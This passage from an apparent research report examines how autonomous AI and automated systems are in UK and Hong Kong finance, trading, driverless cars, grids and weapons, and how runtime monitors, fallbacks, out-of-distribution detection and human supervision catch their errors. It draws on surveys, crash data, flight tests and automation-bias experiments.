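The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published with the FCA on October 26, reports on the fourth in a series of surveys of British financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about AI agents.

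| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act by themselves, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Firms could report more than one kind of agent. The 2% figure for broad autonomy probably understates how many firms let agents act alone in the sense defined earlier. The agents behind the 46% figure work within predefined rules, and some of them may not need approval before each action. This matters more if the rules are loose.

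Firms are more cautious about trading. DIGIT found that at most 9% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, including plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

With only two firms out of 105, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, even if the 105 were a random sample. They may not be, because firms that completed the long survey may differ from those that didn't. The survey percentages also give every firm equal weight, although according to Lewis Silkin, ten respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems rated as having high materiality, or impact on the business. If one of those ten gave its agents more freedom, the effect on the market could be large but the percentage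 would barely change.

### Bought-in systems and the comparison with 2024

In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of 118 firms used AI. This is hard to compare with the 86% in 2026 because the respondents and questions changed.

The 2% figures in the two surveys aren't comparable because they are shares of different things. In 2024, 2% of all uses of AI were fully autonomous, whereas in 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents. If 100 firms each ran 50 systems and two of the firms had one autonomous system each, 2% of firms would have an autonomous system, but only 0.04% of systems would be autonomous.

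The share of systems from outside suppliers is a closer match. DIGIT reports that it rose from 33% to 39% overall, and from 35% to 53% among highly material systems. Some of this rise could still be due to the change in respondents.

Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, compared with 24% for systems they had bought. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for highly material bought-in systems. The question in the 2024 survey was about firms' understanding of their AI in general, so its results can't be compared with these figures to tell whether understanding has improved.

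A bank that doesn't know what data its supplier used cannot easily tell which market conditions the data left out. It could still detect a problem by monitoring the system's results, but only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring.

The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers. This supports one premise of Danielsson's monoculture argument, that firms depend on a few providers. It does not show that the firms' systems would sell at the same time, especially as most of the firms use agents for office work, coding and advice.

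### Hong Kong and the problem of definitions

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. They used it mostly for office tasks and software development, but also for some trading-related activities. HK01's percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that the SFC counted the 20 institutions and not all 98 firms. If so, 30% means six institutions.

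The regulators in Hong Kong and Britain surveyed different kinds of firm and may have meant different things by an agent, so the gap between 30% and 80% does not show that British firms are far ahead. The SFC also published no share for broad autonomy. But its chief executive, Julia Leung, called human review of every intermediate step unrealistic, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026), so the regulator seems to expect agents to do more by themselves.

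Other surveys produced very different results. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) describes a second Hong Kong study, in which 13% of financial institutions had implemented agentic AI. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, or 29 times the British figure for broad autonomy. Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys define autonomy, because an agent that files a document without asking could count as autonomous in one survey but not in the other.

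### Where the 60–70% figure comes from

Anand and colleagues wrote in the European Central Bank's research bulletin that algorithmic trading "based on machine learning" already accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, which seems hard to reconcile with low reported autonomy. They took the figure from Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2025), and the bulletin presents its authors' views, not the bank's.

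The section of that report on AI-powered trading gives no share of trading volume for machine learning, but it includes a chart of the share of algorithmic trading from 2004 to 2016, based on a 2018 Goldman Sachs publication. Algorithmic trading includes hand-written programs, such as the one that sold 75,000 E-minis during the Flash Crash, so the 60–70% figure most likely describes automated trading in general. Similar estimates existed by about 2010, when WatersTechnology's *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl* put the automated share of the New York Stock Exchange's daily volume at 60–75%.

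Machine learning may influence a lot of trading. A Dutch regulator surveyed firms that trade with their own money and found that 80% to 100% of their algorithms relied on it. But Foucault and colleagues note it is unclear whether those algorithms learned how to trade or only produced forecasts for hand-written trading rules. They also report that some banks use reinforcement learning to carry out large orders. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of how much trading volume trained models control.

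Even a high figure for algorithmic volume would be compatible with the British survey, because choosing an investment and carrying out the purchase are separate decisions. *Why AI hasn't taken over the financial markets. Yet*, an older World Economic Forum article, describes choosing investments as mostly human and carrying out purchases as mostly algorithmic. Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares, and a broker's program splits the purchase into 5,000 orders of 200 shares. All million shares count as algorithmic volume, though a person chose what to buy and how much.

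The two figures also measure different things. A handful of high-frequency firms can account for a large part of the market's volume, but each would count as only one firm in a survey. The 2024 survey's list of sectors did not name high-frequency trading, so these firms may have had little influence on its results.

### Counting brief crashes and trading halts

Price records don't depend on firms' descriptions of themselves. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for every case in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. They argued that the fastest ones came from programs reacting to one another,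 since people could not have responded in time.

The prices alone cannot confirm this explanation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined brief crashes from four volatile months and traced about two thirds of them to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order trades immediately on one exchange, even if other exchanges have better prices. A large one can use up the offers near the current price on that exchange and cause a brief crash without a chain reaction. The 18,520 events are therefore not a count of cascades, and the data do not show how many involved trained models.

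*The Drift Burst Hypothesis* (Christensen, Oomen and Renò, 2022) used a statistical test to find short, unusually steep price trends in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. These occurred about once a week on average. Most at least partly reversed, so they did little lasting damage. The paper treats the trends as a regular result of how traders supply liquidity.

Another count comes from trading halts, which US exchanges impose on a single share or fund when its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. On August 24, 2015, they imposed 1,278 such halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. So many halts in one day made funds difficult to price, because traders could not trade some of the shares the funds held. The same number spread evenly over a year, about five a day, would hardly disturb the market. Like the price data, the record of halts does not identify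 the programs behind the trades, and ordinary bad news can also trigger a halt.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

The best operating records for systems with learned components that act alone come from driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's cars drove all 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to the end of January 2025. The human drivers drove similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas.

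| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 82% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injuries in junction collisions is 87% to 99%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the cars don't look safer merely because crashes caused by others were left out.

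The main reason for caution is that Waymo employees wrote the paper. Outsiders can check the crashes in a federal database of mandatory company reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The injury rate for human drivers includes an estimate of crashes never reported to the police. The comparison needs this adjustment because Waymo must report even minor crashes, but a different estimate would change the size of Waymo's advantage.

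Insurance records support the result. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which had nine liability claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would have had about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo employees helped write this study too, so it isn't fully independent.

In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) of the University of Central Florida found that automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human-driven ones in most situations, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds when turning. They compared accident reports without knowing how many miles the vehicles had driven in each condition, and they included several companies' automated vehicles, some with a person at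 the wheel. Their results are a reason to examine those conditions separately, but they do not contradict Waymo's lower overall crash rate.

None of these studies can establish how often driverless cars kill people. At the national rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles.

### Good averages and simultaneous failures

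An 85% reduction in serious crashes benefits the people who would otherwise have been hurt, and a rare failure elsewhere does not cancel that benefit. But an average failure rate per mile or per trade does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once.

Two fleets of 1,000 driverless cars can have the same average rate of breakdowns but affect a city very differently. In the first, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any day, independently of the others, so about one car breaks down each day. In the second, cars break down only when a shared fault stops all 1,000 at once, which happens on one day in every 1,000. A city can easily tow one car a day, but 1,000 stopped cars could block its ambulances.

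The second fleet may even look safer, since it has about a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of getting through a year without a breakdown. Adding cars would not help reveal the fault, because 10,000 cars in the same blackout count as only one trial in the 3/n bound.

Crash statistics also leave out failures that are not crashes, such as most of the stoppages in San Francisco. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it recalled its software to correct the behaviour. The cars ran the same software, so the fault could recur across the fleet without affecting the injury rate.

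Trading data offer direct evidence that usual behaviour can change when many things go wrong at once. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) studied trades on Nasdaq. When a single share moved sharply, high-frequency traders usually cushioned the move by trading against it. When several shares moved sharply together, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied. The average result was reassuring because most sharp moves involved single shares, but it did not hold for simultaneous moves, which matter most for financial stability.

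### Scarce counts for grids and weapons

Electricity regulators appear to have published nothing comparable to the British survey of financial firms. Companies sometimes release results from other kinds of infrastructure. In 2018, Google announced that a trained system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres and cutting the energy used for cooling by an average of about 30%. Google said operators could take over at any time. This is evidence that such control can work, but a data centre's owner can test it one building at a time, which is much harder on a connected grid.

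Public counts for weapons mostly cover equipment. In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute identified at least 49 deployed types of weapon that could detect and attack targets without human intervention. It did not count how many of each type were in service, and many were air-defence systems, which often relied on hand-written rules. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. That gives some idea of the scale of deliveries, but not of how many attacks used the kits or how often the software followed the wrong object.

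## Engineering safeguards and how well they have worked in trials

Engineers can widen the data a model learns from, limit where it may run, flag unfamiliar inputs and hand control to a simpler system when danger is close. They usually combine several of these safeguards because one may catch a failure that another misses.

### Wider data, simulation and stress scenarios

Developers can widen a model's training data by randomly changing weather, sensor errors or equipment failures between simulated runs, so the model cannot depend on any single setting. This works if real conditions fall within the range the developers chose to vary.

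Racing drones whose training is too specific can do well on one track and poorly on another. The National Academies' 2025 study describes drones that learned by reinforcement learning and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, human champions easily outperformed them. Training on many random tracks might have made the drones slower on the original track but better on others.

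Developers can also choose dangerous conditions to test, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid with 100 major components has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. At one minute per simulation, one computer could test every pair in under four days and every set of three in 16 weeks, but sets of four would take about seven and a half years. Each combination also needs testing at different levels of demand. Developers therefore have to choose which scenarios to run, and could easily leave out one like the Iberian voltage cascade.

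A controller can collect data on a real machine if a separate safety check, which researchers call a shield, overrides its dangerous actions (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). This partly addresses the concern that a half-trained controller could black out a city. However, a shielded controller never enters the most dangerous states, so its data contain no examples of escaping them.

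### Checking the operating domain

Engineers can turn an operating domain into a set of measurable limits, such as wind below 12 metres per second, and have software compare them with sensor readings. The system switches to its fallback when a reading goes outside a limit. The method depends on the limits covering every condition that matters and on sensors being able to measure each one. Unusual behaviour by other drivers, for example, is harder to measure than position.

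The software also has to act before the machine reaches a limit. In trials that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe, a small four-rotor drone stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence. That speed is about 28 metres per second. If a drone can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it needs

28²/(2 × 10) ≈ 39 metres

to stop, so a check that started braking at the fence would fail.

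A system can also fail while every reading is within its limits, as Uber's car did in Tempe. A check that stops a system when it leaves its domain becomes less useful as the domain widens. Hodge and colleagues point out that the domain of a car with the highest level of automation is the whole real world. Such a car could never leave its domain, so the check would never stop it.

### Out-of-distribution detection

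An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

One common score accounts for how measurements vary together. Suppose that temperature and electricity demand had a correlation of 0.9 in a grid's summer data. If a and b are the distances of the two readings from their averages, measured in standard deviations, the score is

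√[(a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19]

A hot afternoon with high demand (a = 2, b = 2) scores about 2. An equally hot afternoon with unusually low demand (a = 2, b = −2) scores about 9. Separate checks on temperature and demand would miss the difference, because each reading is two standard deviations from its average in both cases.

The threshold determines how many warnings the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose that one hour in 1,000 is truly novel, and that the detector catches 90% of novel hours but also raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 hours, it catches 90 of the 100 novel hours and raises 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more novel hours, as in these illustrative figures:

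| Threshold | Novel hours caught | Ordinary hours with an alarm | Alarms in 100,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real | Novel hours missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 10 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 1,079 | 7.4% | 20 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 160 | 38% | 40 |

The best threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. The low threshold produces more than one alarm a day, which is tolerable if each alarm only makes the controller keep more power in reserve, but not if each one shuts down a power station.

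Detectors of unfamiliar images can do well in tests. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images caused a false alarm. A simple detector based on the model's confidence missed 34.7% of images from another collection, while their improved version missed 4.3%. The result may not carry over to subtler changes, such as unfamiliar markings on a familiar road, because images from a separate collection may be easier to spot.

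Some detectors miss even obvious differences. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data. A detector that flagged only improbable images would have missed them.

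### Conformal prediction and its margins

Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's output, with a guarantee of how often the range will contain the right answer. Suppose a utility wants a range around its demand forecast that contains the actual demand 90% of the time. It takes 99 past days that it did not use for training, called the calibration set, and sorts the forecast errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 300 megawatts, the range is the forecast plus or minus 300 megawatts.

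The guarantee depends on tomorrow being the same kind of day as the 99 calibration days. If it is, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This holds even if the forecasting model is poor, though a poor model will produce a wide range.

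The 90% is an average over all days. If one day in 1,000 is a crisis, the range could fail in every crisis and the guarantee would still hold.

A distribution shift breaks the guarantee because tomorrow is no longer like the days before it. If the errors follow a bell curve and all of them triple, as the average error roughly did in France's first month of lockdown, the range of 300 megawatts will contain the true value only about 42% of the time.

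Robust versions widen the range to allow for a shift of limited size. If a shift can increase any error by at most 100 megawatts, widening the range to 400 restores the guarantee. If the errors on up to 5% of days could instead become arbitrarily large, the utility can use the 95th smallest error in place of the 90th. But if this could happen on 10% of days, no finite range would be enough.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two moving obstacles. They created ten test settings by changing the obstacles' speeds and destinations, and aimed for 90% reliability. When the vehicle made one plan at the start and followed it, the standard method often led to unsafe paths. Generating artificial calibration data for the new conditions did not solve the problem by itself, but with an extra margin added,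 the vehicle stayed safe in nearly every run and met the 90% target in all ten settings. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions for the methods without a margin, because the vehicle could correct its path as the obstacles moved.

The size of the shift still has to be estimated, and Rahaman and colleagues did this from data on the new conditions or similar ones. Their image of those conditions came from a generator trained on five of the ten settings. The other five mostly lay between these, so the test was easier than a wholly new situation. They leave to future work the case in which other road users react to the vehicle. Planning could also be too slow, since it took up to about half a second per step when it included the artificial data, while the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second.

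### A runtime monitor with a simple backup

A range around a prediction does not stop a dangerous action. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that complex learned models offer no guarantee of how they will perform. The Simplex design gets its guarantee from a runtime monitor and a simpler backup controller instead:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
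2. The monitor calculates where that action would take the system by the next check.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still bring the system to a safe state from there without breaking a limit.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Suppose an obstacle is 41 metres ahead and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. If the learned controller commands the car to hold its speed, the car will be 39 metres from the obstacle at the next check, which is too close to stop. The monitor therefore blocks the command, and the backup controller brakes while there is still room.

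The backup does not have to drive as well as the learned controller, or even reach the destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. Because the monitor treats the learned controller as a black box, engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, according to Hobbs and colleagues. They add that developers still need some confidence in the controller.

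The main assumption is that the monitor's model of the machine is accurate. If ice halves the car's braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the monitor will still intervene only when the obstacle is 41 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 14 metres per second (50 km/h). Assuming icy roads all the time would prevent this crash, but the backup would then interrupt many safe journeys.

Engineers must also decide when the backup should return control to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently. Their version returns control after the danger has passed and retrains the learned controller to avoid the same mistake. They tried it on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. Returning control too soon could make the system switch back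 and forth, so some designs wait until the system meets a stated condition.

Normally, engineers must prove in advance that a backup controller is safe, which rules out many capable ones. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In a simulation, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

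### Results from real aircraft

A similar safeguard has already saved pilots' lives. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014, takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who fainted in a sharp turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

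*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, which would eliminate nearly three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

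These figures come from the system's developers, and a count of saves does not show how often the system intervened too late or without need. Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them, but starting the recovery at the last moment leaves little room for error.

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler design, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly:

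command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's weight, λ, is e^(−βh), where h is the margin that would remain if the backup took over immediately and β is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose they choose β so that λ halves with every 200 feet of spare altitude. The pilot's command then has a weight of 87.5% with 600 feet to spare and 50% with 200 feet. With no spare altitude, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

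The aircraft passed all 14 tests over five flights, even when pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the ceiling and dive below the floor. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, and the aircraft exceeded its 4g limit by a fraction of a g because it took a moment to respond to commands.

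Fourteen successes alone are limited evidence because, even if the tests were independent, they would only put an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate. The mathematical proof behind Guardrails adds confidence, but it treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind.

The aircraft can fly under AI control, but a human pilot flew these tests, and Auto GCAS was also protecting human pilots. These flights therefore show that such monitors can override a dangerous command in a real aircraft. The evidence that they can contain a learned controller's mistakes comes largely from simulations. A learned controller might make different mistakes from a pilot, such as reversing its commands many times a second.

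### Robust and adaptive control layers

A monitor intervenes when danger is close, whereas a robust or adaptive controller works continuously to keep the machine behaving as expected. Robust control uses settings that work for every disturbance up to a chosen size. Adaptive control estimates the disturbance and corrects for it. For example, if a drone's model predicts an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared but a headwind reduces the actual acceleration to 1.5, the adaptive controller commands an extra 0.5 without identifying the cause.

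In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat and colleagues combine an adaptive layer with a learned controller that copies an expert. They train the controller to avoid the copying errors that the machine's own motion would make worse. Engineers can add the adaptive layer without changing how they train the controller. The combined design has been tested only in numerical experiments. However, Gahlawat and colleagues note in *L1-DRAC* that the underlying method, L1 adaptive control, has flown on a Learjet and on NASA's 5.5%-scale model of an airliner.

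Adaptive control can itself cause accidents. In 1967, the adaptive controller on an X-15 rocket plane kept the control surfaces oscillating during a dive, which prevented a recovery, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died. L1 adaptive control separates estimating a disturbance from correcting for it, which helps engineers make the estimate fast without making the controls react violently.

No controller can correct for a disturbance stronger than its motors or control surfaces can overcome. An adaptive layer also cannot detect a bad plan. If a learned vision system mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the layer will keep the aircraft on course for the taxiway.

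### Choosing a fallback

How much a monitor helps depends on how safe a state its backup can reach. Hobbs and colleagues note that cars and helicopters can come to rest in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving, so its fallback might be to circle. The radius of the circle is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the circle is about 14 kilometres across. The aircraft needs that much clear airspace, and circling is safe only until its fuel runs low.

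A grid controller cannot stop either, because supply must match demand at every moment. It could hold its last instructions to power stations, which might work for a minute or two, but if demand is rising by 20 megawatts a minute, the grid will be 300 megawatts short after 15 minutes. A safer fallback is to hand over to a simpler, hand-written controller that keeps balancing the grid while operators investigate. Disconnecting equipment protects it but can harm everything still connected, as happened in Spain when the generators' protection disconnected them.

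A fallback that works for one machine may cause problems when many use it at once, as with Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests and the trading firms' pauses in the Flash Crash. Engineers therefore need to test what happens when every machine uses its fallback at the same time. They could give a fleet of cars several fallbacks, such as pulling into a side street, or limit the number of cars in an area to what remote staff could handle in an emergency.

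### Do monitors share the model's blind spots?

Critics object that a monitor built from the same data as the model may fail in the same situations, as a second model may. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. If its monitor misses one error in 100, whatever the cause, an uncaught error occurs once in 100,000 hours. But if half of the errors come from situations absent from both systems' data, and the monitor misses all of these, an uncaught error occurs about once in 2,000 hours.

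The objection applies strongly to conformal prediction, because its guarantee comes directly from the calibration data. It applies less to out-of-distribution detection, because a detector needs only examples of familiar inputs. But developers usually test the detector on the unfamiliar examples they can think of, and it may miss others, as happened with the house-number photographs.

One safeguard is to give the monitor a source of information different from the controller's. According to AFRL, Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain rather than a model trained on past crashes. The map may be wrong or out of date, but there is no particular reason to expect its errors to coincide with gaps in a learned controller's data.

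A monitor can check the consequences of an action without recognising the situation that led to it. Auto GCAS did not need data on fainting pilots to save the student pilot who fainted in 2016, because it only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. The same is true of monitors that limit a generator's voltage or keep a car a minimum distance from obstacles.

This second reply depends on accurate readings and on a limit that engineers can write down. If a learned vision system fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on it may approve a path through that person. A separate radar would help, but some limits are hard to express as measurements. According to the National Academies' study, the complexity of most robotics problems restricts the use of mathematical guardrails. Engineers can give a voltage monitor a maximum in kilovolts, but the Patriot crews in Iraq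 needed to know whether an approaching object was friendly, and they could not have determined that from a limit on its speed or altitude.

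## Whether human supervision catches the errors

When engineers cannot reduce a decision to a measurable limit, it usually falls to a person. How many of the system's errors that person catches depends on their time, skill and information.

### Three arrangements and the time they leave

A person can approve each action, watch the system and veto its actions, or set limits beforehand and let it act alone within them. These examples give a rough idea of the time each arrangement leaves for a decision:

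| Arrangement | Trading | Air defence | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Minutes or longer for a dealer considering a proposed purchase | About one minute for the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado | As long as a stopped car can wait for a remote worker |
| Watch and veto | Less than a millisecond per trade at the rate of Knight's faulty router | About 22 seconds if a missile flying at 900 metres per second first appears 20 km away | At most 5.6 seconds between detection and impact in Tempe |
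| Set limits beforehand | Hours or days before trading | Hours or days before an attack | Months, during development |

Knight was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to veto one by one, but its staff had 45 minutes in which they could have disconnected the whole router. A supervisor who is too slow to judge single actions may still be able to stop a long run of bad ones.

People have the most time to think when they set a system's limits in advance, but they must then decide without knowing the particular case. An officer who authorises an air-defence battery to fire at anything descending steeply towards it cannot foresee which friendly aircraft will later fit that description.

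The wording of a request may also affect how much people trust it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment on identifying targets, in which people distrusted a software agent most when it advised them by saying what it "thinks" a target is. Another version said that it had marked the target and left the person to consent. The paper suggests that people may have been readier to take that wording at face value.

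### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators an arbitrary collection of the rest. These include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Operators lose the skill of controlling a process by hand when they stop using it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching a machine do the job, the expert may perform like the novice. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but operators who have to take over in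 an emergency don't have time to do this.

Supervisors also become less attentive when they watch a display on which little happens. In the best-known test by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly one jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge cited Mackworth when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, but that overstates the decline in this test.

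Requiring operators to respond regularly does not ensure that they pay attention either. Bainbridge noted that people can write readings in a log without noticing what the numbers are. Train drivers can learn to answer devices that check they are awake so automatically that they pass even when their awareness is poor, according to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026).

An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, the controller may open the inlet valve further and keep the level normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over with little warning and no spare inlet capacity.

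Bainbridge recommended alarms, regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as specific responses. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response essential. She argued that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

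Her argument predates modern trained models but applies to them because it concerns the operator's role. She wanted computers to reach decisions by methods that operators could follow, so that an operator who disagreed with a decision could find the step they disagreed with. This condition is harder for large neural networks to meet because they usually don't provide a sequence of steps to follow.

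### Experiments on following bad advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Most of the experiments described here test only whether people follow wrong advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one, and then had to recall which symbol one of the images had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with each answer, and participants did not know that it did so at random.

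Before the robot responded, participants were right 72.1% of the time. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers. Their accuracy fell to 53.8%, which removed most of their advantage over guessing. If their first answers were equally accurate in those trials, they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they could still tell good answers from bad ones to some extent.

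The task encouraged people to defer to the robot. They could not check the symbol again, never learned whether they had been right, and on average rated their initial confidence at only 55 out of 100. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce military procedures, so the 58.3% is not an estimate for real drone crews.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a task that people could check. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the results were:

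| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are shares of all the trials counted, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow the advice when it was wrong.

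The cadets were also better at the task: they were right in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, barely better than guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training made the difference.

Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. This error, called algorithm aversion, can also be fatal. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

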